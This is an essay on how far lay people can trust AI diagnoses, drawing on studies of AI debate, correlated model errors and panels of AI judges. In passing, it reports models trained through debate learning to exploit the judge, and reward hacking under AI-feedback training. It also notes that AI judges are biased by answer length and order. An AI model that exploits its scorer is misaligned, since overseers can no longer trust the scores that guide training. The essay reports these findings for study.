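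In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debates made its answers worse, whereas people with such beliefs tended to improve. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, and the models probably knew most of the facts already.

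That may also explain why studies disagree about whether people or AI models judge better. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time and their best AI judges 76%, on stories that neither had read. On Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 claims, people and an ordinary AI judge were both right about 70% of the time, and AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time.

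Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments and could change their verdict when the two answers swapped places, sometimes while remaining more than 98% confident. Their human judges had little such bias and tended to be less confident than their accuracy warranted.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five model combinations, the critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

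The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. For example, a critic might point out an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could then try that input. In the two combinations that showed no benefit, the judges checked the solution less once they had a critic and treated its disagreement itself as evidence. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a patient could easily make the same mistake by treating the critic's objection as evidence against the diagnosis instead of looking at the laboratory sheet.

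Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. If this holds for human judges, a patient could get most of the benefit of a debate by asking a second system for its strongest objection and checking that objection.

The evidence on training AI systems through debate is newer. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kenton and others, *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF*, as the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their scoring less than models given standard training with AI feedback. They also cite work in which debate training improved mathematical answers, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

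### Better justified, or only more often true

If reliability justifies a belief, as many externalists hold, then the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had strong justification for their verdicts and those in Carro and colleagues' study had very little, even though both groups benefited from debate.

Debate made the beliefs of Khan and colleagues' judges more often true, and an internalist, who looks at the judges' own reasons, would say it also made them better justified. The judges had seen genuine passages from the story, and knew that an opponent who had read all of it had failed to explain those passages away. Of the judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. The judges also had some sense of when their evidence was good. In debates that they only read, they were at least 75% confident on about two-thirds of the questions, and were right on 94% of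 those.

Carro and colleagues' judges read two short cases and could not check the facts in either. Some probably recognised a weak argument or remembered something relevant, which gave them a reason for their answer. The rest could say only that one side had sounded better. They did not know how often the better-sounding side was right, so the debate gave them little more than a slightly higher chance of being correct.

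This difference in accuracy matters when a debate goes against a system with a good record. Suppose a system that is correct in about 95% of such cases diagnoses iron deficiency, and the patient then reads a debate and finds the case for thalassaemia trait more convincing. If verdicts after such debates are right 57.6% of the time, the patient should still be about 93% confident in the original diagnosis. If they are right 88% of the time, as with the hidden stories, that confidence should fall to about 72%, low enough to make an iron test worthwhile before starting iron tablets.

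## Whether agreement among other people or other models adds support

A patient who is unsure about an AI system's diagnosis can show it to a friend, ask a doctor, or ask a second system the same question. If the others agree, the patient will probably feel surer, but how much surer they should be depends on how the others came to agree.

### Goldman on numbers

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more by hearing it from any number of followers. Similarly, a rumour gains no support from people who repeat it without having had access to the facts.

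When a guru makes a claim, a second person's agreement adds support only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Reliability alone is not enough. A follower who always agrees with the guru is exactly as reliable as the guru, but would have agreed with the claim even if it were false. Even someone who follows the guru only 40% of the time adds nothing if they do so equally often when the guru is right and when the guru is wrong.

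Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time about whether people have iron deficiency. The patient starts with even odds, and the system says that they have it, so the patient should be 80% confident. A second source, also right 80% of the time, then agrees:

| Second source | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
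| Independent | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 94% |
| Partly dependent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Pure copy | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 80% |

The partly dependent source agrees with the first system more often than the independent one does, but its agreement provides less support. It objects to only 40% of the first system's mistakes, while the independent source objects to 80%.

Goldman describes two ways a second person can be at least partly independent of the first. They may reach the belief without relying on the first person at all, as when two people witness the same crime or two laboratories run separate experiments. A blood test for iron would give the patient this kind of independence. Or the second person may listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first person never considered, and find that the objections fail. A haematologist would be independent in this way if they read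 the AI system's explanation and checked whether thalassaemia trait could account for the results.

A friend who reads the explanation and finds it convincing adds very little support. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, people switched to the AI adviser's right answers only about 1.1 times as often as to its wrong ones. If the friend responded as those people did, the friend's agreement would raise the patient's confidence from 80% to about 82%.

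Goldman also warns against siding with the larger group when experts disagree, because the smaller group may be more reliable and its members more independent of one another. Creationism would not become more credible if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener may treat sources as independent unless there is evidence otherwise. There is now a good deal of evidence that AI systems are not independent of one another.

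### Asking the same system again

A patient who asks the same system again in a new conversation is consulting nearly the same source twice. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students put each question to a model 50 times. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of cases. Those consistent answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for its most common answer across all cases, so consistency was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

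Repetition was more informative with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, when it wrote out its reasoning. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when its answers were that consistent. A patient who asks the same system five times should not count five matching diagnoses as five opinions, though differing diagnoses do show that at least one is wrong.

### Different systems with the same mistakes

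Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

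Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and would attract people too. But the reason hardly matters to the patient. If iron deficiency is the plausible wrong answer for someone with thalassaemia trait, a second system may well give it too. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may be no better at revealing the remaining ones.

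Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than 2.6.

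Agreement was still useful, since the models were right 91% of the time when all nine agreed, while the majority answer was right 63% of the time when they did not. But 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, and independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent. That estimate assumes people answer separately, and friends who have discussed a question do not.

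The same correlation gives a rough idea of what a second system is worth to the patient. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, both will be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 10% of the time if the correlation is 0.39. If the error rates and correlation are the same on true claims, the second model's agreement should raise the patient's confidence from 80% to about 87%.

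The formula also shows why choosing an accurate second model may help more than choosing one from another company. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models, partly by training simple classifiers on each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it did not fall.

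Their paper also suggests a check that needs no medical knowledge. The patient can ask each system whether iron deficiency is more likely than thalassaemia trait and then, in a separate conversation, whether thalassaemia trait is more likely than iron deficiency. A system that answers yes to both has given at least one wrong answer. In tests with yes-or-no questions, two models that both accepted a false claim had also both accepted the opposite claim in between 30% and 78% of cases. The rest of their shared errors were consistent, so this check would have missed them.

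Every model in a very large panel can get the same problem wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or about 5%. A standard statistical model that accounted for the correlation between pairs of models' errors predicted only about 2%. On those 17 problems, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have produced the right one.

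### Votes and second reviews

A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A lay person who can find out which system has the best relevant record may therefore do better to follow that system than the majority.

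A second system may be more useful as a critic. Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. Reviews by different models overlapped less than repeated reviews by the same model, which suggests that the second model caught some things the first had missed.

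The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining two different models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the writer. Song has no raw output for the writer's reviews, so the comparison is less secure. Even the mixed pair missed more than two-fifths of the errors, so a patient whose second system finds nothing wrong with the diagnosis should become only somewhat more confident.

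### Groups of people and panels of AI judges

People can also pool their judgments after hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read debates between two AI systems. With a simple vote, groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the votes of more confident people counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Most of that improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added about four percentage points. A gain of roughly that size is expected, because if three independent people are each right 61.3% of the time, their majority will be right about 67% of the time. Small groups of people who are only slightly better than chance are still fairly unreliable, even if their members judge independently.

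The groups that discussed the question did not become more accurate by doing so. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. A patient who wants several friends' opinions would do better to ask each friend separately, and to ask how sure they are.

In one study, researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had panels of three or seven judges evaluate debates. Neither the debates nor larger panels significantly improved accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

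The discussions show one way this can happen. In panels made up of copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they gave up a wrong one:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

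The panels of copies may have behaved this way because wrong arguments were more persuasive, or because the judges with false beliefs followed their instructions more rigidly. The pattern reversed in varied panels, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, so the experiment does not show which difference helped. The result is still a reason to distrust a consensus among copies of one system, even if they seem to have reached it through discussion.

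### When everyone asks the same systems

Leefmann and Lesle rely on other people to expose false claims, because they expect a falsehood to keep raising new doubts in the listener's community. This safeguard depends on people's doubts being at least partly independent. Suppose each person a patient tells about a false diagnosis has a 20% chance of raising a doubt that nobody can answer. If ten people react independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will expose the problem. If all ten take their doubts to the same AI system and respond to its answers in the same way, the chance could be as low as 20%.

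Leefmann and Lesle make an exception for a deceiver who persuades the whole lay community, but a popular AI system could have the same effect without anyone meaning to deceive. Using several systems would help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

To test whether this happens, researchers could introduce the same true and false claims to several communities, some sharing one AI system, some using a variety of systems and some using none. They would then count how many doubts people raised about each claim and how many they later dropped. The safeguard would be failing if people dropped their doubts about false claims much faster in the communities that shared a system than in the others. Outside an experiment, it would be a warning sign if people who consult AI systems increasingly made the same mistakes as one another and as those systems.

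In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI models make similar errors on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro reports that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The figure for the models probably overstates their similarity, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

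Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but both also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no statistically significant sign that AI had influenced people.

This is weak evidence that the safeguard still works. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after the start of February 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for long. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models so, unlike a patient with a blood test result, they had little reason to defer to the models.

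Spiro also found that people's errors on five topics already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed, although five topics are too few to establish a pattern. The models may have learned common human mistakes from their training text. If so, a friend who has never used an AI system may still share its misconceptions, and researchers would have to show that the resemblance grew as people began to consult AI systems before concluding that people got their mistakes from them.
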